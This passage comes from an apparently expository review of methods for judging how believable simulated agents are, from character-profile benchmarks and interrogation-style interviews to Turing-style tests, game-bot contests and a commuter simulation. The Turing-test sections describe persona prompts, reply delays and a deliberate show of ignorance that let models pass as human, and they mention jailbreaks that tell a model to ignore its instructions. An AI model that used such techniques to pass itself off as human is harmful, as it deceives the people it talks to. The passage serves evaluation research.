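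SimulateBench also measured robustness, meaning how much a model's accuracy varied when one detail of a profile changed. The researchers altered the character's birth year, race, surname or education, adjusted the questions to match and ran the test again. The robustness score is the standard deviation of the accuracy across these versions, divided by the mean accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy stayed between 73 and 77 per cent across the versions of Homer. LongChat-7B, a small open model, fell from 48 to 36 per cent when Homer's education stopped at middle school instead of high school, although that change should not make the rest of the profile harder to read.

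A good robustness score means little on its own. Vicuna-7B was one of the steadiest models because it was wrong about equally often for every version of Homer, scoring 45 to 47 per cent. The benchmark tests reading comprehension, and no judge assesses whether the character is convincing, although Xiao and colleagues present the whole benchmark as a measure of believability. An agent needs reading comprehension to stay in character, but comprehension does not make it lifelike.

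### Interviews as interrogations

When questions are separate, an agent can look up each answer in its profile without reconciling it with the others. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by borrowing from a declassified CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Its automated interviewer asks ten background questions, then forty more that each follow up on the agent's earlier answers. It also searches the web for the places and organisations the agent mentions. At the end, it repeats the ten background questions.

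Chained questions can expose contradictions that only appear across three or more answers. One agent gave three answers that were each believable on their own: it named its spouse, later said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and later still dated the marriage certificate to 2018.

Kim and colleagues interrogated 63 real people in the same way as eight groups of agents. They recruited through participants' acquaintances and avoided crowdsourcing sites, where people may answer carelessly or paste in text from a language model. Participants answered as themselves, which avoids the main weakness of Smallville's human baseline. On internal consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, people scored 0.90 and the best group of agents 0.81.

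The agents scored lower than people because they dodged questions or gave irrelevant replies. People gave a substantive answer 86 per cent of the time, while the groups of agents ranged from 81 per cent down to 11. People contradicted themselves in about 6 per cent of their answers, and five of the eight groups of agents did so less often. But an agent that never says anything definite can't contradict itself, so the score combines consistency with how often the answers are substantive, and is low if either is low.

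The human baseline also exposed a flaw in the scoring. When the interviewer repeated its background questions, some people replied that they had already answered, and the language model scoring the interviews marked this as inconsistent. Most groups of agents matched or beat people on this part, perhaps partly because they never objected to the repetition. Other groups failed badly, and one agent changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. With only ten agents in each group, small differences between groups mean little, but failures that large are hard to dismiss.

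### Saying and doing

An interview tests what an agent says about itself. The Valentine's Day party in Smallville let Park and colleagues compare this with what agents did. Twelve agents received invitations and five turned up. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three gave reasons for staying away. Rajiv's agent, for example, said he was too busy with an upcoming show of his paintings. The other four said they were interested in the party, but they had made no plan to go.

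The program's selection of relevant log entries may explain this. A question about the party is likely to bring the invitation into the prompt, and an expression of interest is the natural continuation. The invitation may not have been in the prompt when the program planned the agent's day. If so, the interview partly created the interest it recorded. Rajiv's excuse may not be why he stayed away, because a language model can produce a good reason for an absence whether or not that reason played any part in it. People also say they would love to come and then stay at home, so without a human comparison nobody can tell whether four out of twelve is unusual.

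Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, compared models' predictions about people's behaviour with how the models acted when role-playing those people. They used a game in which both are easy to measure. A player receives 10 dollars and sends any part of it to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers first asked three open models how traits such as age or education would affect a player's behaviour, then had the same models play the game as 50 personas.

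How well the statements matched the play depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which groups were more trusting, its ranking typically had a correlation of 0.80 with how much those groups then sent. When they asked it for dollar amounts, the typical correlation was zero. These correlations are coarse because many traits had only a few categories, but the same play cannot both confirm and refute a model's "beliefs" about people. The models also had to predict their own moves over several rounds against a partner with a fixed strategy, and their errors usually grew the further ahead they predicted.

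One remedy is to put the model's stated beliefs into the prompt before it plays. This raised the correlation from 0.40 to 1.00 for the small Llama model and from 0.50 to 0.80 for a larger one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Google's Gemma 2. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that newer models, which reason at length before they answer, may be more consistent.

Language models also describe themselves poorly when they are not playing a character. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that their answers to personality questionnaires are stable but do not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. One possible explanation is that such questionnaires were written for humans, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that language models have, such as refusing harmless requests,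 and gave them to 25 models. Across five traits, the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of samples of their behaviour. Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40. The human ratings agreed reasonably well with those of model judges, so noise in the ratings alone is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

A practical way to evaluate a simulation is to record what agents do as well as what they say. A researcher who asks an agent what it will do at ten tomorrow can run the simulation until then and check. Judges can also rate the actions directly. In *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three raters scored what agents did in scenes such as a job interview and a confession of love. A Smallville-style agent scored 4.21 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.73 for the variety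 of its behaviour. After a setback, agents of this kind typically went for a walk or talked to a friend, which is credible the first time but becomes repetitive.

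## Running a Turing-style test with live conversation

The judges of the Smallville interviews read answers to questions that someone else had asked. In a live Turing-style test, the interrogator chats with a hidden partner and can ask follow-up questions about anything odd. Seemingly minor choices in the setup can change the result by tens of percentage points. Much of the evidence comes from tests by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego.

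*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a public website where volunteers chatted with one partner at a time. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the same researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific to play a single game each. Their later study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (PNAS, May 2026), used Turing's format of two hidden partners, one human and one machine.

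| Test | Hidden partners | Time limit | Best language model | Real people | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One | 5 minutes | GPT-4, 49.7% | 66% | 22% |
| 2024 | One | 5 minutes | GPT-4, 54% | 67% | 22% |
| 2026 | Two | 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, 73% | 27% | 23% |
| 2026, longer games | Two | 15 minutes | GPT-5, 59% | 41% | 17% |

Each percentage is the share of games in which the judge took that partner for a human. In the last two rows, the figure for real people covers only their games against the model named, so the two figures add up to 100. The researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that judges were trying.

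### One hidden partner or two

A two-party test, with one hidden partner and a single verdict, needs fewer people online at the same moment. The verdict also can't depend on how human a rival seems, which Jones and Bergen gave as a reason for using this format. But it does depend on how suspicious the judge is. In 2023, judges took real people for machines in about a third of games, perhaps because they assumed that few people were online or hated the idea of being fooled. GPT-4's score of 49.7 per cent was therefore close to chance but well below what real people scored with the same judges. The gap had closed by the time Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the 2024 study, which added a test in which students took GPT-4o for human in 77 per cent of games and real people in 71 per cent.

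In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one partner is human and has to pick which one, so a suspicious judge can no longer call everyone a machine. A score of 50 per cent means that judges picked the machine as often as the person. The judge can also compare the machine's replies with a real person's instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. One drawback is that the judge has to divide their attention between two partners. In the five-minute games of 2026, a typical conversation had about eight messages, so the judge could ask each partner only about four questions.

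Jones and Bergen expected the three-party format to be harder for machines. Their main results don't show whether it is, because they include no model tested in both formats with the same instructions.

### Time and topics

Conversations are usually limited to five minutes, the time Turing gave the average interrogator in his prediction. Shorter games leave little room for questions. *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game with more than ten million conversations, allowed two minutes in total and 20 seconds per turn. With any fixed limit, a program can also avoid questions by writing long replies that use up the time. Jones and Bergen reduced this risk by capping messages at 300 characters.

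To find out whether five minutes was too short, the researchers ran 396 further games that lasted at least 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the games used GPT-5 with the same persona, and judges picked it over the real person in 59.3 per cent of them. GPT-4.5 had scored 76 per cent with participants from the same website, but the model also changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop came from the extra time.

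Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, was tested in both versions. With these participants, its score fell from 65 to 56 per cent, while ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17. Both drops suggest that longer conversations help judges somewhat, although either could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen suggest testing conversations of an hour or more, which would be closer to the length of a real online fraud.

In all of these tests, judges could talk about anything. This lets them look for weak spots the researcher hasn't thought of, but most judges just make small talk. A set topic would make games easier to compare and would suit a simulation with a narrow purpose, but the builder might choose a topic on which the program happens to do well.

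### Human partners, payment and timing

The human partners need as much attention as the machines. In all three of their main studies, Jones and Bergen told these partners to convince the judge that they were human, but some of the 2023 volunteers, who were unpaid and came from social media, pretended to be machines for fun. This lowers the score for real people and may make judges more willing to accept odd behaviour as human. Some partners also knew each other, and one pair might have been in the same room, so the researchers removed 11 games in which the judge mentioned this.

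Later participants received money or course credit, but no extra reward for correct answers. Jones and Bergen suggest rewarding accuracy to find out whether judges could do better. In the 2024 study, each person played only once, so judges could not learn during the test. The 2026 participants received no feedback and played four games as judge and four as the human partner, so judges and human partners came from the same population.

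Judges can also use what they have in common with the other human players. Students, for example, can ask each other about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. To give the models a fair chance, Jones and Bergen put some of this shared knowledge into the models' prompts, including the psychology department's current courses, along with news from after the models were trained.

An instant answer to a long question reveals a machine, so the researchers delayed its replies. In 2023 the delay was one second plus 0.3 seconds per character of the reply and a random amount, so a 40-character reply took at least 13 seconds. Judges cited slow replies as a sign of a human about equally often for people and machines, so the delay seems to have been about right.

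The wait before a game could also reveal whether the partner was a machine, since finding a human might take a minute and starting a program only a second. The website therefore delayed each game with a machine by the average wait of the last five human pairs. When few people were online, however, players met one machine after another and came to expect another. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of their 6,845 games because the judge had just played three machines in a row.

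### The persona prompt

The instructions given to the model probably matter most of all these choices. In 2023 Jones and Bergen tried many prompts with GPT-4, and success rates ranged from 6 to 49.7 per cent. The best prompt described a young, slightly cheeky person who types quickly in lower case, makes spelling mistakes, is bad at maths and doesn't much care about winning the game. It was a lightly edited version of a prompt that scored 39 per cent, with an instruction to be a little less informal. Similar edits to other prompts did not help, and Jones and Bergen often could not say why a prompt worked.

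Luck is unlikely to explain the best prompt's score, even though picking the top result from many prompts can favour a lucky one. The website sent more games to prompts that were doing well, so the winner's score is based on 855 games, and a slightly modified version reached 54 per cent with new judges in 2024. The 6 per cent, by contrast, comes from only 18 games.

The three-party study directly measured the effect of a persona. Some machines received a basic prompt containing the rules, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and the two models that used it after trying five prompts and seven models. The 158 Prolific participants and 126 students played 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

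| Machine | Chosen as human, Prolific | Chosen as human, students | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Telling GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old doubled its score, and judges then took it, rather than the real person, for the human in nearly three out of four games. A machine can seem more human than a person because judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines talk, and a real person may fit that idea badly. Jones and Bergen note that the human partners might have done as well if they had received the same instruction.

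Jones and Bergen don't think the persona makes the result a trick. They say that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that without them a language model would admit to being one. They also argue that in a three-party test a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with, which superficial tricks can't achieve. This second argument is less convincing, because the judges' reasons were often superficial. The most common kind, at 27 per cent, was style of language, such as a typo. If style decides many verdicts, a program can win them by following a prompt that tells it how to write.

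The models could not find a suitable persona for themselves. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that they can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer leading models, and newer ones may need less help.

### Why the tests include ELIZA

Judges who pick at random will choose any machine half the time, however bad it is, so a score of 50 per cent could mean a convincing machine or inattentive judges. To tell which, researchers can add a manipulation check, a condition where they know what attentive judges should find, such as games against ELIZA. In the five-minute games of 2026, judges chose the real person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time, so they can't all have been guessing when they failed to identify GPT-4.5.

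Such an easy check shows only that judges can detect a crude difference, and they might still miss a subtler one. ELIZA also did surprisingly well for a program of its age, matching GPT-4o with the basic prompt. Its faults have started to look human as chatbots have become polite and fluent. Some judges chose it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI, and some of the 2023 judges thought it was too bad to be a current system.

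### What judges asked, and what worked

Jones and Bergen classified what the interrogators did in the three-party games, and one game could fall into several classes. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked the partner outright whether it was human in 19 per cent. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined they would, in only 12 per cent.

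Judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. A language model can easily give a good answer about being in love, for example, because its training text contains many descriptions of it. However, few judges tried jailbreaks or nonsense, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Assigning strategies to judges at random would show whether the strategies themselves help.

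Advice of this kind also dates quickly. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, among the highest figures, and those who asked about logic and maths were right 78 per cent of the time. Two years later, asking about human experiences was among the weakest strategies.

Judges were most accurate when they based their verdict on how a partner handled questions, such as always asking one back, or on gaps in the partner's knowledge. One judge correctly identified a partner as human because they didn't know something that any AI should know. Being well informed now counts against a partner in this test, which may be why a persona that is bad at maths does well.

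### Tests in which the machine was easy to spot

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found the opposite, with 36 of 37 interrogators correctly identifying GPT-4-Turbo as the computer in a three-party test. The participants were students and others at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The researchers placed the interrogator and the human partner in separate, supervised rooms, gave everyone a practice round and set no time limit. The interrogator used one laptop for each partner and ended the game by putting a sticky note marked "human" or "computer" on each. Games lasted about 14 minutes on average.

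Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's parlour game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Only 16 of 37 interrogators identified the players correctly, so the men fooled 57 per cent of them. The machine fooled 3 per cent of interrogators, so it fell far short on the comparison that Turing proposed. The men's success also shows that interrogators could not easily catch every impostor, even with this careful set-up.

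Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines succeeded in earlier tests because the time limits were short. Their own data give this little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Jones and Bergen's judges still failed to identify the machines in 15-minute games, which were about as long as the average game in New Zealand.

The prompt is a better explanation. The New Zealand prompt asked for formal language, replies of up to two sentences, few questions in return and frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd mixture for a student chatting with other students. Temtsin and colleagues chose their model by asking it a few questions themselves, whereas Jones and Bergen tested their personas on human judges. GPT-4o, a close relative of GPT-4-Turbo, also did badly with San Diego's students when it had only the basic prompt, but they still chose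 it as the human in 17 per cent of games, well above the 3 per cent in New Zealand. The practice round, the quiet rooms and the freedom to keep asking questions may explain some of the remaining gap.

In a smaller test by Restrepo Echavarría, nine of ten interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 after seven-minute games. They said they could tell because its answers were more intelligent than the person's, which is the weakness that Jones and Bergen's persona hides. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test. Temtsin and colleagues object that ten games are too few for a reliable result, and that the published account does not make clear whether the interrogators chatted with both partners at once, which would have made it easier to compare the replies.

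These results are compatible because a model can be easy to spot with one prompt and hard to spot with another. A Turing-style test therefore measures a particular combination of model and prompt. Someone who wants to know whether a model *can* pass should search for a good prompt, as Jones and Bergen did. A low score with one untested prompt shows only how the model does without much help.

### The Turing Hotel

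Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, had participants judge one another instead of using separate judges. Seventeen people and 19 agents run by language models met online in rooms of four, under the names A, B, C and D. They chatted for three minutes with no set topic and without being told how many of them were human. Every participant, human or machine, then had to say which of the others were human before moving to a new room.

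Human participants were 72 per cent accurate at identifying the humans in the room, and the machines were 47 per cent accurate. It is not clear how hard this was. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else, which someone guessing would get right one time in eight. But they also report accuracy separately for each language model, which makes more sense if they scored each judgement about a single participant.

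On that reading, 28 per cent of the participants were human, and the human judges marked about 25 per cent of the machines as human. This follows from two other figures: judges marked 66 per cent of the humans as human, and half of all the participants they marked as human were machines. The judges could clearly tell people from machines to some extent, but someone who called every participant a machine would also have scored 72 per cent, because 72 per cent of the participants were machines.

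The agents were not very good at passing as human. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, while the agents wrote more than three times as many words per message and sent about three and a half times as many messages. People also made spelling mistakes about twice as often. All four models were small open ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do in the same setting.

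When everyone is a judge, one short conversation produces up to four sets of verdicts. A group chat is also closer to a simulated town or online forum than an interrogation is. But making everyone a judge changes how people behave. In *Human or Not?*, where both partners judged each other, players spent some of their two minutes arguing that they were human, and some imitated a chatbot to mislead their partner. In the Turing Hotel, the talkative agents also crowded out the people, which left the judges with less evidence. A researcher could limit the number of messages, but that would make the conversation less natural.

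### Fooling a judge and playing a character

Jones, quoted by UC San Diego, calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Most simulated agents are instead meant to do what their character would do, whether or not anyone is trying to detect a machine. An agent playing a retired doctor should know a lot about medicine and may write in complete sentences. In a Turing-style test, judges could easily find it less human than an evasive teenager who types in lower case.

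Researchers should therefore test an agent with the same prompt, memory and settings that it has in the simulation. If they add an instruction to convince the judge, or a persona that works well on judges, they are testing a different system. Neither GPT-4.5's 73 per cent nor GPT-4-Turbo's failure in New Zealand shows whether the model would make a believable patient or voter.

The human partner needs a task that matches the simulation's. For a simulated patient, the partner could be a real patient with the same complaint, or an actor who has studied the same case notes, talking to the judge under the same time limit. The judge should ask only questions that a doctor might ask. This rules out jailbreaks, which are the most reliable way of exposing a language model. The researcher already knows that the simulated patient runs on a language model, and needs to find out whether its behaviour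 in the consultation would pass for a real patient's.

Side-by-side comparison and matched delays work here as they do in an ordinary Turing-style test. A version of the agent without its log or case notes would be a more useful weak system than ELIZA, because it lacks what should make the character convincing. If judges can't tell that version from a real patient either, they are probably responding to the model's general fluency, and a good score for the full agent would be weak evidence that it plays this patient well.

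## Judging conduct instead of talk

Most of what a simulated shopper or commuter does involves no conversation, so an observer has to judge it by where it goes, what it chooses and how it reacts to obstacles. Game researchers worked on this problem for years before language models, using bots, programs that control a character in a game. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues distinguish between believing that a character is a real living being and believing that a human player is controlling it. Tests of game bots usually concern the second belief. Observers already know that a character like Mario isn't a living being, so the quality of the animation hardly matters and judges have to go by what the character does.

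### The BotPrize

In the BotPrize, a competition first held in 2008, judges played Unreal Tournament 2004 alongside the people and bots they were judging. Players in this game run around a virtual arena, pick up weapons and shoot one another. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes the first final, which had five judges, five human players and five bots. In each round, a judge played for ten minutes against one person and one bot, then rated both on a five-point scale from a not very humanlike bot to a human. Judges could rate both opponents as human, or neither.

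The human players were moderately skilled students who played to win a small cash prize and had no reason to help or mislead the judges. Hingston gave all the characters the same appearance and random names, and switched off the chat. He also cut weapon damage to a fifth of the normal level, which gave judges more time to watch a character before it died.

A player needed the top rating from four of the five judges to pass. Three of the five humans passed and none of the bots did, although two bots convinced two judges each. Every human had a higher average rating than every bot. The number of kills, the obvious statistic in a game like this, would not have separated the humans from the bots, since the highest scorer was a bot that ranked eighth out of ten for humanness.

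Judges correctly identified bots by stupid behaviour, such as getting stuck on a wall, and by a lack of aggression. Good tactics and adapting to an opponent usually indicated a person. Skill was a poor guide, because judges doubted some of the better human players, and programmers could make a bot more convincing by having it miss. One judge mistook a person for a bot partly because the player "ran in perfect circles around me".

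*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes rules that made judging part of the game. Players carried a special gun with one setting for bots and another for humans. The right setting killed the opponent and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. The wrong setting killed the shooter and cost 10 points. The organisers later removed the penalty and let players change their verdicts until the end of the game.

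Two bots passed in 2012, when the prize required a humanness rating of at least 50 per cent. According to New Atlas, a technology news site, MirrorBot scored 52.2 per cent and UT^2 scored 51.9, while the previous year's best bot had scored 37.5. The four human players averaged 41.4 per cent. Two of them scored above 50, the higher at 53.3, so the other two must have averaged about 30. The University of Texas at Austin's *Artificially intelligent game bots pass the Turing test on Turing's centenary* (2012) gives similar figures, 52 per cent for both winners and 40 for the average human.

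The judging method may have helped MirrorBot. As Polceanu, Mora and colleagues explain in *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, the bot copied the movements, aim and jumps of players who were not attacking it with a harmful weapon, after a delay close to human reaction time. The judging gun did no damage, so someone who approached the bot only to judge it was an ideal model to copy. A judge looking for signs of a human could therefore have been watching a copy of their own movements.

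### Playing along or watching

The judges in the Turing Test Track of the 2010 Mario AI Championship only watched. Togelius and colleagues showed 60 visitors to a games fair in Hong Kong recordings of five bots and one person playing a version of Super Mario Bros. Each recording lasted 20 to 30 seconds, long enough to complete or fail a short level. After each one, the visitors voted on whether a human or a computer was playing, or said they were undecided.

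The human player received 22 "human" votes and 32 "computer" votes. The best bot, REALM, received 17 "human" votes and 30 "computer" votes. The gap of five "human" votes could easily be due to chance. REALM started its jumps before the edge of a gap, moved in both directions and went after useful items. A bot that ran forward and jumped constantly convinced nobody. The only human recording came from a fairly skilled player who explored little, so the result is weak evidence of how often people in general would pass for human.

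Togelius and colleagues chose this format because they think taking part distorts judgement. A judge who is also playing has less attention for judging and affects the behaviour being judged. Players can also treat the judging as a game in itself. At the 2010 BotPrize, some players concentrated on the judging and others on the shooting, and some deliberately tried to look less human. One person played the judging game so hard that he was rated the least human player, below every bot.

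They also argue for asking judges which of two players seemed more human instead of asking for a score. One judge's 3 out of 5 may be another's 4, and a direct comparison avoids this problem. So does a yes-or-no question, which Togelius and colleagues used in Hong Kong because it was simple to run at an unfamiliar venue. But the result then depends on how suspicious the judges are, as in a two-party Turing-style test, and more than half of the visitors took the human for a computer.

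The best argument for having judges take part is that they can provoke reactions. In 2008, one BotPrize judge found a trick, specific to the arena, for evading the bots. The human players worked out what he was doing and countered it. Someone watching a recording sees a test like this only if a player happens to try one. For the 2009 contest, Hingston added a weapon that froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, which is useful only to a player who realises that the target can't move and switches to an ordinary weapon. People adapted to it easily. A researcher could stage the same kind of surprise for every person and every agent, then show recordings of their reactions to judges who don't also have to play.

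The 2014 BotPrize used both methods on the same four people and six bots. The players judged one another during the game, and online viewers judged clips of the recorded matches. The table gives the percentages that Polceanu and colleagues report.

| Humanness rating | Average human | Average bot | Best human | Best bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From players in the game | 16.6% | 12.8% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
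| From viewers of clips | 68.0% | 63.6% | 82.4% | 73.3% |

People watching clips gave far higher ratings to both humans and bots, so scores from the two methods cannot be compared directly, but the gap between humans and bots was about 4 points with either method. With so few players, this does not settle which method is better. The viewers rated one human above all the bots, but they also rated three of the bots above the other three humans. Conditions in the game mattered too, since in one low-gravity arena the players spent most of their time gliding through the air and even the humans looked like bots.

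Even, Bosser and Buche (2021), in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games*, wanted people to judge bots during a game without the judging changing how they play. Many online games already have a form for reporting other players, so the researchers let people use one to report suspected bots. They assume that the more reports a bot receives, the less believable it is. The method suits any simulation that people take part in, such as a training exercise, because participants can carry on as usual and report only what strikes them as odd.

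### Measuring movement without judges

Panels of judges are slow and expensive, which is a problem for a developer who wants to try hundreds of versions of a bot. Tencé and Buche (2010), in *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented Toward Behaviour Believability for Video Games*, proposed recording people once, summarising their behaviour as vectors and measuring how far each new bot's vectors are from theirs. They intended the method for bots still in development, and human judges would still assess the finished bot.

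They tried it on movement in Unreal Tournament 2004. Eight times a second, the program measured how sharply a character had changed direction. It sorted these angles into 20 bins covering a full circle, and the share of observations in each bin made up the vector. A second vector recorded the angle between the directions in which a character was moving and aiming. Six people played against one another for 20 minutes, and eight bots with different skill settings played under the same rules.

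The answer depended on how the researchers compared the vectors. They first used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of bins that vary most between players and plots the players along them. On both plots, a straight line separated all the people from all the bots. But this analysis treats the bins as unrelated, even though a turn of 18 degrees is much more like a turn of 36 degrees than one of 180. So the researchers also used the earth mover's distance, which treats each vector as a row of piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one row into the other. Moving earth to the next bin takes little work, so small differences in angle add little to the distance. By this measure, the people and the bots were much more mixed.

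Tencé and Buche suggest that both results are right. People steer with a keyboard, which limits the directions they can move in, and the bots did not copy this limit. The bots' movement could therefore resemble human movement overall but differ in detail. The differences may also come partly from the opponents, since people played only against people and bots only against bots. A judge might not notice these measured differences, and Tencé and Buche leave that question open.

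The vectors also leave out what was happening at the time. A bot that turns at all the right angles but never in response to an enemy would get a perfect score. Tencé and Buche planned to add vectors for particular situations and measures of the time between events, such as reaction time. Some evidence suggests that measures of this kind can match people's judgements. *Imitating human playing styles in Super Mario Bros* (2012) compared several ways of making a program play like a person, and the same method ranked first both on a measure of similarity between recorded games and among human spectators. Some of the methods worked by maximising that measure, so the spectators' verdict is more informative.

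### Commuters in GATSim

Agents built on language models can have jobs, families and errands, so judges need to assess their choices as well as their movement. *GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) simulates 70 residents of a small town with a road network and a metro. Each agent has a written profile and a memory of earlier journeys. It plans its day and can change the plan when it is delayed. One agent, for example, waited nine minutes for the metro and then changed the departure time for his lunchtime museum visit.

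To test individual decisions, the researchers asked five people to role-play agents in 10 travel scenarios each. For each scenario, the person and the agent both received the agent's profile, the traffic conditions and the relevant memories, then wrote down their reasoning and what they would do next. A language model, whose reliability as a judge is a separate question, compared the 50 pairs of answers without being told which was which. It rated the agent's answer more realistic in 23 pairs and the person's in 20, and called 7 ties.

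This is consistent with no difference between the agents and the people, as the researchers' statistical test confirms. They also report a 92 per cent probability that the agents do at least as well as the people, but that figure seems to count the seven ties as wins for the agents. Without the ties, the same kind of calculation gives about 67 per cent.

More importantly, the human answers came from role-play rather than observed travel. Like the crowdworkers in the Smallville interviews, the participants were playing someone else. Liu, Li and Ma say that participants often struggled with the amount of information about that person's activities and acquaintances, which a real commuter would already know. The judge also saw written reasons and plans rather than journeys, and the criteria for realism included how logically an answer justified its decision. People who take the same bus every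 morning out of habit might do badly on that criterion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the agents with people's real travel, and say that such a comparison would be difficult to arrange and would raise privacy concerns.

The simulated traffic has the same limitation. On the first Monday, only seven agents reached work on time at 8:00 because of congestion, and by Wednesday the morning peak had moved earlier. In another run, the researchers halved the capacity of one road for an hour on a Tuesday morning. On the next two mornings, almost no agents used that road at peak times, although it was fully open again. Liu, Li and Ma call this over-reaction realistic. Real drivers do avoid roads where they have been stuck, but checking whether nearly all of them would do so for two days requires traffic counts from before and after a real closure.

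### What to show a judge, and for how long

A replay works best when movement or timing matters, because the judge can see hesitations, detours and collisions. It should look the same whether a person or a program produced it. In a simulated town, people should therefore act through the same characters and controls as the agents, or the judge might recognise them by the controls alone. Even, Bosser and Buche found that most earlier tests with recordings showed the game from a player's point of view. They think a camera following the judged character could work well, but nobody had tested this properly. They also recommend training novices before using them as judges or human players, because a confused beginner looks much like a bad bot.

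A log is better for finding out whether an action made sense. GATSim, for example, automatically moves agents home if they have not got there by the end of the day. A judge who watched only the mornings would see nothing wrong, but a complete log would show the jump. If a language model wrote the log, though, the judge may assess the prose instead of the conduct. A plain list of times, places and actions avoids this if the human records have the same format. Maps are useful for questions about many agents at once, such as where queues form, but they don't show who is in the queue or why.

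How long a test should last depends on the behaviour being judged. The tests that Even and colleagues reviewed ranged from 20-second clips to 15-minute games. Half a minute may be enough to show how someone plays Mario, but Tencé and Buche's movement vectors took 15 to 20 minutes to settle. Daily routines need at least a whole day, because judges who see only one lunch cannot tell that the agent is about to eat a second.

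Some faults take even longer to notice. For instance, a judge would have to watch in the evening and know the opening hours to notice the Smallville agents that walked into closed shops. If an agent makes such a mistake on one day in ten, independently of other days, a judge would have to watch 29 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Researchers can divide the days and agents among several judges, and speed up the replay when little is happening. Once one judge has spotted the fault, researchers can search the log to count how often it occurs. They should count going to a closed shop, which people also do by mistake, separately from going inside.

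## What counts as a pass

Researchers often say that a machine has passed if the judges' accuracy is not significantly different from 50 per cent, the rate they would reach by guessing. A difference is usually called significant if there is less than a 5 per cent chance that guessing would produce one at least as large. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the judges were guessing, because there may have been too few judges to detect a real difference.

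If a machine passes whenever judges' accuracy is not significantly different from chance, the easiest way to get a pass is to run a small test. Suppose 20 judges each have to say which of two partners is human, and 14 get it right. Judges who were guessing would score at least this far from 10 about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant and the machine passes, even though the best estimate is that judges recognise it 70 per cent of the time. With 10,000 judges, 5,100 correct answers would be significant, so the machine would fail even though judges could hardly recognise it.

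Careless judging also makes a machine more likely to pass. If attentive judges would be right 70 per cent of the time but half the panel guesses at random, overall accuracy falls to 60 per cent. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tried to discourage this by quizzing participants on their instructions and raising the pay of both the judge and the human partner from 50 cents to a dollar if the judge answered correctly.

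### Setting a margin in advance

To show that judges can't tell two sources apart, a researcher has to show that any difference is too small to matter. This requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference the researcher is willing to ignore. Suppose the margin is 10 points either side of the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so that accuracy has to lie between 40 and 60 per cent. If 52 of 100 independent verdicts are correct, the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from about 42 to 62 per cent. The machine has not passed, because the interval extends past 60. If 208 of 400 are correct, accuracy is still 52 per cent, but the interval is about 47 to 57 per cent, which is inside the margin, so the machine passes.

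The standard method, two one-sided tests, is slightly more lenient. It allows a claim of equivalence at the 5 per cent level when the 90 per cent interval lies inside the margin (*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, 2026). The smaller test still just fails, with a 90 per cent interval of 43.8 to 60.2. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends reporting the interval with the margin, which lets readers see how much the verdict depends on the margin.

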